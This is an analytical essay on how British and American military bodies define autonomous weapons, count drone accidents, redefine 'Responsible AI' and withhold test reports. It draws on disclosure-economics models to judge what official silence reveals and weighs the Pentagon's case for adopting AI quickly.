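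The British definition mattered because the government also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. No existing machine understood a commander's intent in the way the doctrine seemed to require, so the promise ruled out almost nothing that engineers could build at the time. Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, warned in its statement *Lords AI committee* that Britain could acquire weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control and still fell outside its own definition.

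Two House of Lords committees have objected to Britain's policy on defining autonomous weapons. In 2018 a committee on artificial intelligence criticised the definition's high threshold and concluded that it limited Britain's part in international talks. In 2023 a committee on AI in weapon systems complained that Britain had no operational definition. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, that committee wanted the government to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. Its proposed wording for "fully" was close to the American definition.

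The UK government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) says that campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons, which it calls "a threat to UK Defence interests". Ministries seldom say so openly that their interests affect how they define a term. The reason may still be a good one, since a treaty that bound Britain but that Russia ignored would leave Britain worse off.

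The ministry also objected that the committee's wording described what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon whose crew always kept its autonomous functions switched off. The objection is fair, but the American directive uses similar wording and handles the problem with exemptions.

The ministry promises "meaningful human control" through human involvement, which it defines broadly to cover the many points in a system's life at which qualified people influence, direct or limit its behaviour. These include testing and software updates as well as the moment of attack. Almost any weapon would have some human involvement in this sense, so the assurance means little unless the ministry also says who can stop a particular attack and how late they can do so.

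Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records that peers disagreed in April 2024 about the government's refusal to adopt a definition. Lord Browne complained that critics had to guess at the government's approach. The government was understood to use NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that left words such as "desired" and "goals" unexplained. Earl Attlee was not troubled by the refusal because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. His argument applies equally to a high threshold for autonomy and a fixed one.

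### One munition under both definitions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives and explodes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, applies the American definitions to one of them, Russia's V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself. A weapon of this type gets different labels depending on how its crew uses it:

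| How the crew uses it | US directive, 2023 | Earlier British doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| An operator marks one truck on the video, and the munition follows it after the radio link fails | Semi-autonomous | Automated |
| The crew has seen a tank column and launches towards it; the munition finds the tanks when it arrives | Semi-autonomous, if procedures make it likely that only those tanks are in view | Automated |
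| The crew sends it to patrol an area and attack any vehicle of a stored type | Autonomous | Automated |

Under the British doctrine, the munition never counts as autonomous, because comparing camera images with a stored list does not involve understanding a commander's intent. It may not count as automated either, since nobody can fully predict what image-recognition software will do in a new landscape. A weapon could therefore fit neither British category, and an official could still truthfully say it was not autonomous.

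The American definition separates the uses better, but the middle row shows its weakness. If the column drives at 30 kilometres an hour and the munition takes ten minutes to arrive, the tanks may be five kilometres from where the crew saw them, and other vehicles may be in view instead. The software could be identical to that in the bottom row, in which case the lower category depends on the crew's procedures and the designers' intentions. The directive requires approval for weapons with both modes, so the Pentagon cannot avoid review just by choosing the milder label. To avoid it, the Pentagon would have to maintain that nobody intended the weapon to patrol and choose its own targets.

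### Software that only recommends

The British and American definitions both concern machines that carry out attacks. According to the transcript of a British parliamentary inquiry, a witness said that artificial intelligence might identify a target and pass it to an ordinary fighter jet, and warned against a definition too narrow to cover this. The American directive applies only to weapons, so it would normally not cover software that only lists people to attack.

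Israel's use of such software in Gaza is the most disputed example. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a program called Lavender, which scored people there on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to them, staff checked several hundred of the names early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without a thorough check. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

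The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. In a statement the Guardian published, it described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Neither account comes with records that outsiders can check. The officers spoke from first-hand experience and broadly agreed, but they were anonymous and all spoke to the same journalist, who did not publish the sample behind the error rate. The military described the rules analysts were supposed to follow but released no logs of how long they spent on each name. In February 2023, before the war, the head of an artificial intelligence centre in the army's signals-intelligence unit told an audience at Tel Aviv University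 that his team had used machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas. He was describing a 2021 operation, not Lavender, so his lecture does not confirm Abraham's report, but it does make the military's broad denial hard to accept as written.

The narrower statement, that the software assists analysts, could be true even if everything the officers said was accurate, because an analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. "Assists" can describe either a 20-second approval or an hour-long check, although reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours of work at the first pace and 37,000 hours at the second.

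If the sample contained 300 names, a ten per cent error rate would be consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 14 per cent. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list would be 3,700 wrongly marked, but not everyone on the list was attacked. The error rate also leaves out bystanders who died in strikes on people the program had marked correctly. It depends, too, on who counts as a member of Hamas. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said that the training data had included civil defence workers. Counting such people as members when checking the sample would have produced a lower error rate.

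### What counts as a serious crash

The American military services sort accidents into classes, largely by cost. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, an accident that caused at least $1 million of damage was in Class A, the most serious. The Pentagon raised the threshold to $2 million in October 2009 and to $2.5 million in October 2019. An accident is also in Class A if it causes a death or a permanent total disability, or destroys an aircraft. The rule on destroyed aircraft does not apply to drones in the Pentagon's three smallest size groups, which weigh less than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), so the loss of one is classified only by its cost.

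The following examples use round figures for the damage and assume that nobody was hurt:

| Accident | Fiscal year 2009 | Fiscal year 2015 | Fiscal year 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper lands hard, $1.5 million repair | Class A | Class B | Class B |
| Reaper lands hard, $2.2 million repair | Class A | Class A | Class B |
| Reaper destroyed | Class A | Class A | Class A |
| Shadow destroyed, $750,000 loss | Class B | Class B | Class B |

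Raising the Class A threshold from $2 million to $2.5 million would cut a year's total from 20 accidents to 16 if four of them cost between those amounts. A spokesman could then announce a 20 per cent fall even though the crews had flown no more safely.

Inflation justifies most of the increase, since $1 million in 1989 was worth a little over $2 million in 2019. If the Pentagon had left the threshold alone, more and more accidents needing only routine repairs would have counted as Class A, and the services' records would have seemed to get worse. The new threshold went somewhat beyond inflation, but comparing figures from before and after the change without mentioning it is a larger problem.

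The rule for small drones matters more as the Pentagon buys thousands of them. If a unit crashes 500 drones worth $5,000 each during a year's training, it loses $2.5 million of equipment. But each crash counts as a separate event, so the unit can report no Class A, B or C accidents. This is sensible accounting for drones that commanders expect to lose, but soldiers can't learn from it how often the drones crash.

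The best-known independent count of drone crashes avoided some of these problems by including two classes of accident. Craig Whitlock of the Washington Post spent a year obtaining more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records, largely through freedom of information requests. In *When Drones Fall from the Sky* (2014), he reported that 418 large American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, 194 of them in Class A accidents and 224 in Class B. Counting only Class A would have missed more than half of these crashes, including the typical loss of an Army Shadow.

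No one seems to have published a comparable total for later years. In 2016 Whitlock reported that 20 large Air Force drones had been in Class A accidents during 2015. Adding these to the Post's total gives at least 438, but this leaves out 2014, everything since 2015, and, for 2015, the other services' accidents and all Class B accidents. *Accidents Will Happen* (2019), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, counted more than 250 crashes of large military drones worldwide between 2009 and 2018, mostly from public reports. That is well below the Post's figure, which covers one country over a slightly longer period. The two counts used different criteria, but the difference suggests that many crashes are never reported in the press.

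None of these totals is a crash rate, which would require flight hours or landings, as the dispute over the Predator showed. Official accident figures also exclude aircraft that an enemy shoots down. In March and April 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in about six weeks, according to the Associated Press. Excluding these losses is reasonable in a safety record, since better maintenance would not have saved the aircraft. But a commander estimating how many Reapers will survive a month of war also needs the number shot down.

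### How "responsible" changed its meaning

A military can also keep a reassuring term and change what it covers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, traces the Pentagon's use of "Responsible AI". In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its use of artificial intelligence was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo turned them into six tenets covering matters such as oversight and testing, and a 2022 plan listed 64 tasks for putting them into practice.

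According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 artificial intelligence strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Earlier documents mostly concerned what the Pentagon should do to make a system trustworthy, but this addition concerns what a supplier may forbid the Pentagon to do. A programme office could now call a model responsible partly because it came with fewer limits, while the public would probably take the word to mean more limits.

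The change is smaller than it first appears. GAO does not report that the Pentagon repealed the ethical principles, and lawful use remains a condition. Speed was also a goal from the start, since the 2022 plan presented trust as a way to get troops to adopt the technology faster. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the new priority clear in January, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

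GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, which included software for recognising targets and processing surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results. Six officials said their teams had "identified risk(s)" in using the system "in an operational environment". Four said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

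NPR and EconoTimes word these answers differently, which can change their meaning. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four said *no* requirements matched the tenets. That describes a project that has not written any requirements based on the tenets, whereas NPR's wording could describe one whose requirements conflict with them. Missing requirements are more likely than conflicting ones, because some of the projects were at an early stage, and they are also easier to fix. On monitoring, NPR refers to the projects, while EconoTimes refers more narrowly to their outputs. A team might track whether a program is running without checking whether its answers are right.

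A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so the six projects that identified risks are not necessarily dangerous. The other four may be safer or may not have looked. The results also cannot be projected onto the 378 uses of artificial intelligence that the Pentagon had reported by February, because GAO did not choose the ten projects at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

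Most of the ten officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and the official who directed GAO's review told NPR that the tenets were guidance, not binding rules. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps projects apply the tenets, but only three were filled in February 2026, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify responsibilities. It had not carried them out eight days after the report, but that is too soon to fault it for the delay.

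### The case for drawing the line narrowly

A rule has to be precise enough for an engineer or a lawyer to apply, and broad terms are often too vague for that. Horowitz gives the example of "meaningful human control", which he says the American government has consistently opposed because the phrase implies closer supervision than many existing guided missiles receive. The exemptions for defensive weapons also rest on long experience with systems such as the Phalanx gun, which the Navy has used since 1980. If every such gun had to go through two extra reviews, senior officials would spend time on them and learn little.

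Narrow categories can be lawful as well as convenient. A weapon outside the American definition of autonomy still has to pass a legal review, and British weapons remain subject to the laws of war whatever the Ministry of Defence calls them. Fully investigating the loss of a $5,000 drone would often cost more than the drone itself.

These arguments justify using a narrow category to decide which weapons or accidents get an expensive review, but they give less support to using it to tell the public how much risk there is. The Pentagon could keep its $2.5 million threshold for investigations and still publish how many drones of each type crash per thousand flights. That would cost little where units already record their losses.

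In the defence law for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess every "major" artificial intelligence system by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. They accept that Congress had to set a threshold. But a program that recommends which people to attack might have only 200 users, all intelligence analysts, and the Pentagon could complete the required assessments without examining it. Congress could close that gap by also counting as major any system that helps to choose targets, however few people use it.

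## Secrecy and the meaning of silence

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports from its public website. The reports were all unclassified, and outsiders had used them to compare the testers' figures for the Navy's minehunter with the Navy's own. Shortly before the removal, the site's *Publications* page listed 26 reports, one for each year from 2000 to 2025. Babel, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers are now supposed to need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

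Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation for removing the results, which is that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine "disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". But in a letter of 12 August, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the removal looked like an attempt to withhold information the public needs to judge expensive weapons. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, called the secrecy "proof positive that the weapons that we're producing are garbage".

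The removal was incomplete. The watchdog group POGO found that, as of 17 August, many of the files still opened for anyone who knew the address or found it through a search engine, and it put copies on its own site. Foreign intelligence services have had years to save the old reports, so removing the links mostly inconveniences journalists, voters and congressional staff. The security argument is therefore weak for the old editions, though it could be stronger for new ones, which no adversary has seen yet.

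Warren and Norcross asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports and to reply by 26 August. Defense News covered the demand at the end of August. As of early December, nobody seems to have reported a reply or the return of the links. A defence official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future editions would be public. The next edition is due by 31 January 2027.

### Whether the Pentagon had to keep them online

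Section 139, DOT&E's own law, requires an unrestricted version only for Congress, so POGO also relies on section 122a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. That section requires the Pentagon, "to the maximum extent practicable", to post on a public website any report that the law requires it to send to Congress. Congress added this requirement in December 2013 for reports submitted after that date, so it covers the editions for fiscal years 2013 to 2025, or 13 of the 26.

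The law does not require a report to go online if it contains classified or proprietary information, information exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (the main American public-records law), or anything else that the defence secretary determines the public should not have "in the interest of national security". POGO's analysis does not mention these exceptions, and the last one is probably the Pentagon's best defence. But the Pentagon does not seem to have said that Hegseth made such a determination, and according to Babel's account, Henninger gave the order. The law also does not say how long a report must stay online. POGO's cautious claim that the removal "appears to violate federal laws" is fair for the newer editions.

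The exceptions may grow. According to the Reporters Committee, which defends press freedom, the Pentagon has asked Congress to let the defence secretary exempt unclassified information from the Freedom of Information Act. The duty to post would also not apply to a report containing information exempted this way.

### Earlier restrictions

The Pentagon first took the reports offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who ran DOT&E from 2001 to 2005, later told the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, that "the thinking was, why advertise that our weapons don't work". The public could still ask for a printed copy, and private groups posted material from the reports on their sites. Christie favoured putting the reports back online, since the law already allowed sensitive material to go in a classified version.

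Twenty years later DOT&E tried a different method, producing one edition of its 2021 report for the public and a fuller one, marked as controlled unclassified information, for Congress and the Pentagon. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021), the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, said the fuller edition held details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". Pentagon lawyers had told him the arrangement was legal, but he conceded that it did not really meet the spirit of the law. He also said that the services, not DOT&E, decided which information to control. The services could therefore keep test results for their own weapons from the public.

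The public edition left out information on 22 programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022). It omitted details of delays to shipboard tests of the Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, and some of DOT&E's recommendations for the Unmanned Influence Sweep System, a mine-clearing drone boat. In a letter that February, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) listed facts that DOT&E had published in earlier years and now withheld, including measures of the F-35 fighter's reliability and even a basic description of the aircraft. The public edition also left out details of an engine shortage that officials had already discussed in open hearings.

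POGO obtained the controlled edition and posted it in March 2022. Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022) describes how this edition detailed faults that the public one had only hinted at. POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021* says that the two editions overlapped a good deal, but that only the controlled one contained the meaningful details about the F-35.

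These omissions made the F-35 look better, but some others did not benefit any weapon's image. The services also withheld the names of companies that supplied a type of rifle ammunition, and the details behind a favourable verdict on upgrades to the Air Force's air operations centres. Officials hiding only failures would have had no reason to withhold either. The pattern fits a mixture of self-interest and carelessness in marking too much information as restricted.

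DOT&E went back to a single public report in January 2023, after talks with Congress, which had tightened the law a month earlier. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) shows what the public had missed during a year of restriction. DOT&E had withheld the performance of the Army's new combat goggles from the public 2021 edition. The new report said that a test in mid-2022 had found no improvement on earlier faults, and that most of the soldiers had suffered at least one symptom, such as nausea or eyestrain. Readers of the earlier public edition could not have known how serious those faults were.

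### The blocked F-35 audit

GAO has reviewed the F-35's development and production every year since 2005. It completed its latest review on 25 June 2026, and the Pentagon decided that the report contained controlled unclassified information. As a result, the public may read only the title (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*, 2026). Congress's four defence committees received the full text. In July, a GAO spokesperson said there was "no current plan" to release it (Allison, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026).

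The previous year's review found that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. The Pentagon blocked the 2026 review, but in the same month GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) publicly reported that the share of time in which an F-35 could perform all its missions had fallen from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. Officials let that bad news through, so a wish to hide worse findings may not explain why they blocked the review. The review also covered modernisation, and knowing when new sensors or weapons will arrive could help an enemy. That could justify removing some pages, but it is a poor reason to withhold information about late deliveries, which GAO had reported in full a year earlier.

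Foreign buyers had less access than Congress. A British defence minister told Parliament in September that his department had not seen the review. Pugliese (2026) complains in *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?* that Canada, which plans to buy the aircraft, would not say whether it had received a copy.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Grazier's "proof positive" is an inference from silence, and economists have worked out when such an inference is sound. The basic argument comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Both papers consider sellers who know their product's quality and can prove it if they choose.

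Suppose many armed forces have each tested a drone and scored its quality from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but cannot publish a false one. If the public assumed that an unpublished drone was average, at 0.5, every force with a better score would publish. The unpublished scores would then average 0.25, so forces with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. That would lower the average of the rest to 0.125, and the process would continue until only a force with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. So if everyone knows that a force could publish its score, and it doesn't, the public will assume the score is 0.

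The Pentagon's silence in August 2025 about how many Replicator drones it had fielded was fair evidence of a shortfall because it came close to meeting these conditions.

### When some results must stay secret

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that investors know whether a company's manager has any news to report. A manager with bad news can then hide among those with none. Similarly, if some armed forces truly may not release their results, and outsiders cannot tell which, one that chooses to withhold bad results can hide among them.

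Suppose a share *q* of reports must stay secret for good reasons that have nothing to do with the score. The other forces are free to choose, and they care only about how good the public thinks their drone is. They will withhold any score below some cut-off, *c*, which follows in four steps:

1. The unpublished reports are of two kinds. A share *q* of all reports is secret by necessity, with an average score of 1/2. A share (1 − *q*)*c* is withheld by choice, with an average score of *c*/2.
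2. The public cannot tell them apart, so it gives every unpublished drone the average score of the whole group: [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*c*²/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*].
3. A force that scored exactly *c* does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so *c* must equal that average. Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*c*² + 2*qc* − *q* = 0.
4. The positive solution is *c* = (√*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), which simplifies to √*q*/(1 + √*q*).

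For 1,000 reports, the results are as follows:

| Share that must stay secret (*q*) | Cut-off (*c*) | Secret by necessity | Withheld by choice | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 4% | 0.17 | 40 | 160 | 800 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 250 | 250 | 500 |

When some reports have to be secret, forces can also withhold others that they would rather not publish. If 4 per cent of reports must stay secret, forces choose to withhold four times as many, and a reader who assumes that a missing report was withheld by choice will be right 80 per cent of the time. If 25 per cent must stay secret, more forces choose to hide their results, but the same assumption is right only half the time. An organisation with something to hide therefore benefits if the public believes that a great deal has to be secret, even if nobody believes its excuse in any particular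 case.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the need for secrecy is unrelated to the result. For weapons the two are often related, because a weakness that an enemy could exploit is both a bad result and a good reason for secrecy. Suppose a scrupulous air force withholds only those scores below 0.3 that reveal such a weakness, and publishes all the others. Any score it withholds is then certain to be poor, although it has hidden nothing for its own benefit. Silence can therefore be good evidence about the weapon without being evidence about the motives for withholding the score. Grazier treats secrecy as proof that the weapons are bad, which is too strong, since the 2021 edition also withheld details of a success.

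In the model nobody chooses *q*, but under the 2021 arrangement the services decided what had to be secret. Published reports can also be incomplete. A real report contains dozens of results, and a service can release only the flattering ones, as the Navy did when it gave Congress the minehunter's reliability without the counting rules used to calculate it. Readers who see a report may not notice that anything is missing.

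The model also assumes that forces care only about the public's opinion of them, so they publish because silence lowers it. But Congress pays for American weapons, and its defence committees received both the controlled edition of 2021 and the blocked F-35 audit. As long as the committees are satisfied, a service loses little money when the public thinks badly of its silence. Foreign customers are closer to the buyers in the model, but Canada refused even to confirm that it had the audit. Canadians therefore cannot tell whether their air force is withholding bad news or has none to report, which is the uncertainty that Dye described.

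DOT&E withdrew good and bad verdicts together, so readers can't infer anything about a drone from the disappearance of its entry in July 2026. The blanket removal may, however, reflect how officials expect future tests to go. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that officials know the Golden Dome missile shield will do badly in realistic tests. That is a guess about motives, and an office that took its own warning about AI seriously could equally have ordered the removal.

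The same reasoning applies to countries that publish almost nothing. If an army keeps every test result secret by habit, *q* is close to 100 per cent, and its silence about one drone gives readers little reason to assume either a clean record or a disaster. The record of similar machines elsewhere is a better starting point, with a wide margin for error. Only about half of the weapons that DOT&E had enough data to judge over eight years proved effective, and a secretive army has no obvious reason to do much better. Silence is more informative when it comes from a country that used to publish its results.

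### Whether scattered facts add up to a weakness

The Pentagon's argument about combining facts, which American lawyers call the mosaic theory, deserves a serious answer because the method works. For example, one year's test report might say that an unmanned boat steers by satellite navigation and uses a camera as a backup. The next year's report says that the camera can't guide the boat in fog, and a budget document names the port where the boats will be based. None of these facts is very sensitive on its own, but an enemy who combined them might decide to jam satellite signals near that port on a foggy morning.

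AI reduces the labor this kind of work requires. An analyst might need weeks to read 26 long reports alongside the budget papers, while a language model can search them in a small fraction of that time. Russia and China already employ analysts, so they would mostly work faster, but a militia or a small state might be able to do this work for the first time.

However, the argument could justify withholding almost any fact, since almost any fact could complete some profile. Accepting it without limits would push the share of reports that "must" stay secret towards 100 per cent. As that share rises, the cut-off in Dye's model approaches 0.5, so forces with below-average results stop publishing, and the public can infer almost nothing from silence. Combining facts is also how outsiders learn about problems. The minehunter's lack of progress became clear only when people could compare figures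 from several years.

A more useful test is whether an enemy could act on a particular fact. For autonomous systems the answers vary a good deal:

| Test finding | Value to an enemy |
|---|---|
| Distance and frequencies at which jamming cuts the control link | High: shows where to put a jammer and how strong it must be |
| Camouflage, light or angles that defeat target recognition | High: troops can copy the conditions |
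| What the machine does after it loses its link | High: the enemy can wait along its route home |
| Share of machines ready on a given day | Moderate: helps to estimate the size of an attack |
| Hours between mechanical failures | Low: an enemy cannot cause the failures |
| Number of trials, and how realistic they were | Low |
| Crashes per thousand landings | Low |

Andrei Anisimov reported that operators of the Uran-9 robot in Syria lost control of it beyond 300 to 500 metres among low buildings. An enemy who knew this could choose to fight the robot there. He also reported that its running gear needed frequent repairs, which would have been much less useful to an enemy.

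Sorted this way, the omissions of 2021 look mixed. The controlled edition described how well the combat system of the Navy's newest aircraft carrier could detect and defeat the threats it was built for, and how vulnerable a transport aircraft was to enemy fire. The Navy had good reason to keep both from the public. An enemy would have learned little from delays in testing the Fire Scout drone aboard ship, except perhaps that fewer ships would carry it that year.

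A military has less reason to keep a weakness secret once engineers have fixed it or the enemy has found it. However, a recognition system that has been fixed for one kind of camouflage may still fail against a similar kind. When Ukrainian personnel told Reuters that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming, Russia presumably already knew. Secrecy would have kept the weakness from other adversaries, but also from other buyers.

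### What a redacted report could keep

The lower half of that table contains most of what the public needs to check an official claim. Suppose testers send an unmanned boat on 40 realistic missions and it fails 15. Six failures came from jamming at a known distance, and nine happened because the camera could not recognise wooden hulls against a low sun. A public version of the test report could leave out the distance, the hulls and the sun but still report 15 failures in 40 missions, which implies a true failure rate of about 23 to 54 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It could also say that the boat missed its requirement, that software and communications caused the failures, and that a classified annex gives the details. A minister who called the boat "proven" would then have to explain those figures.

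An enemy would learn from this version that the boat often fails, and might be less afraid of it. Christie's phrase about not advertising weapons that don't work describes this concern, which is separate from the worry about vulnerability profiles. Deterrence does depend partly on reputation, but this reason for secrecy applies only to bad results, which a self-interested programme office would hide anyway. Outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the secrecy, so a government that relies on this reason should expect them to treat its silence as bad news.

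Separating the secret parts from the public ones also takes time, and a cautious official will cut too much because nobody gets into trouble for withholding a harmless number. But the Pentagon has done it before. The Defense Science Board kept its full report on the Patriot classified and still published a summary that criticised the missile's identification system. DOT&E's January 2023 edition, which had no controlled version, described serious faults in the F-35's software.

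Another remedy suggested by Dye's model is to let someone with no stake in the weapon decide what must stay secret. If an independent reviewer certified each necessary secret and published a list of the certified reports, any report withheld without certification would stand out. The public would again assume the worst about it, and the services would again have a reason to publish all but their worst results. The reviewer would need access to the classified data and enough expertise to judge it. DOT&E has the legal right to that access, but in 2021 it left the decision to the services.

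## When the danger is overstated

The Pentagon justified removing its test reports by warning of what adversaries could do with them. Warnings, like reassurances, can serve someone's interests. Arguments about autonomous systems often confuse three warnings: that a country's own machines are dangerous, that the enemy's machines are dangerous, and that delay is dangerous. Each warning benefits different people and would need different evidence to test it.

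| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Our autonomous systems are dangerous | Services and suppliers with crewed machines to protect; testing offices; campaigners for limits | Failure and accident rates in realistic use |
| The enemy's are dangerous | Services and suppliers seeking money for new weapons; the enemy's own exporters | How many the enemy has, and how well they work in combat |
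| Delay is dangerous | Programme offices with a deadline; suppliers with a product to sell | What a month's wait costs, and what the checks would find in that month |

People who gain from a claim may still be right. Air Force pilots had a professional reason to distrust automatic landing, but the Army's system was immature in 2009. It is a mistake, however, to use evidence for one claim to support another. If Russia fields a drone that chooses its own targets, that does not prove the United States needs a similar drone, since jammers might be a better answer. It also does not prove that an American drone fielded today would do better than one tested for six more months.

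### China and the $32 billion request

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, gave the best-known American warning of this kind, that the United States "was not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) places the warning in the American response to China's 2017 national AI plan. The commission called for federal spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which means starting at $2 billion in 2022 and spending $62 billion over five years.

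The $32 billion was for civilian research, so the armed forces would not have received it directly. Technology companies had more to gain. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. These executives also knew the technology better than almost anyone in government, which was a good reason to appoint them.

Five years later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the US position differently. In a strategy memo issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, he told the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries". He wrote that the military had established this lead during President Trump's first term, which ended weeks before the commission published its warning. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 30 April he said, "We absolutely have to stay ahead",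 according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). The Pentagon was requesting $53.6 billion for its drone effort in the coming fiscal year.

The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because the commission was judging whether the country was ready for the future, while Hegseth was comparing its military with others. He also had a political reason to date the lead to Trump's first term. But the commission argued for more money because it said the country was unprepared, and Hegseth argued for more speed because he said it was ahead. If both positions lead to the same request, that request cannot depend on the comparison with China.

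Later evidence mostly supports the claim of a lead. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped to write its current AI policy, told Good Morning America that the United States had "an edge in military AI performance". That does not prove that the commission exaggerated, because a warning can look excessive afterwards if people acted on it and the response worked. Private companies may also have filled the gap, since Hegseth's memo cites hundreds of billions of dollars of their investment. "Not prepared" included no number or date, so nobody can test whether it was right. A forecast that China would field a thousand drones of a certain kind by 2026 would have been riskier to make but easier to check.

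The broader warning that rivals would use AI in weapons has held up well. Allen said that Russia had used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that Chinese manufacturers were developing similar ones. Anyone who had judged Russia by its Uran-9 robot would have expected less. In 2018, Andrei Anisimov forecast that ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years. He may yet prove right about ground robots, but his forecast would have been far too cautious for Russian autonomy in general, since within seven years Ukrainian intelligence was describing a Russian flying munition that searched for its own targets.

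Allen added that Russia introduces AI faster because it worries less about killing civilians and its own troops. A weapon can therefore be in use without being reliable, so a threat estimate needs to cover both use and reliability. An analyst who assumes that every Russian or Chinese weapon works as advertised is assuming a far better record than the Pentagon's own.

Military planners have an honest reason to lean towards the worst case, because underestimating an enemy can lose a war while overestimating one mostly wastes money. This justifies preparing for a threat that may not exist, but an official who tells Congress that the worst case is likely has still overstated the risk.

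### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth's January memo also contains the clearest official statement of the third claim. He wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. The memo does not define the term. His argument runs roughly as follows:

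1. AI will change the character of war within the next decade.
2. The side that learns and adopts faster will gain the advantage, or, in his words, "speed wins".
3. Reviews, certification and testing slow adoption down.
4. Falling behind would do more harm than using imperfect systems.
5. The Pentagon should therefore cut back whatever checks the law does not require.

Hegseth's orders set a target of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should look for obstacles. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, found that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks,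 so meeting the 30-day target would require much faster authorisation.

The fourth step matters most, and it compares two quantities. Suppose an army could field 200 self-driving supply trucks now, or wait six months for a test that would find and fix a dangerous fault. Each truck makes one trip a day, so the fleet would make 36,000 trips in 180 days. If the fault kills someone once in 10,000 trips, fielding the trucks now will kill about 3.6 people on average. If the army waits and war breaks out, it will lose four drivers a month whom the trucks could have replaced, or 24 over the six months. Waiting is therefore safer only if the chance of war is below 15 per cent. If the fault kills only once in 100,000 trips, that threshold falls to 1.5 per cent.

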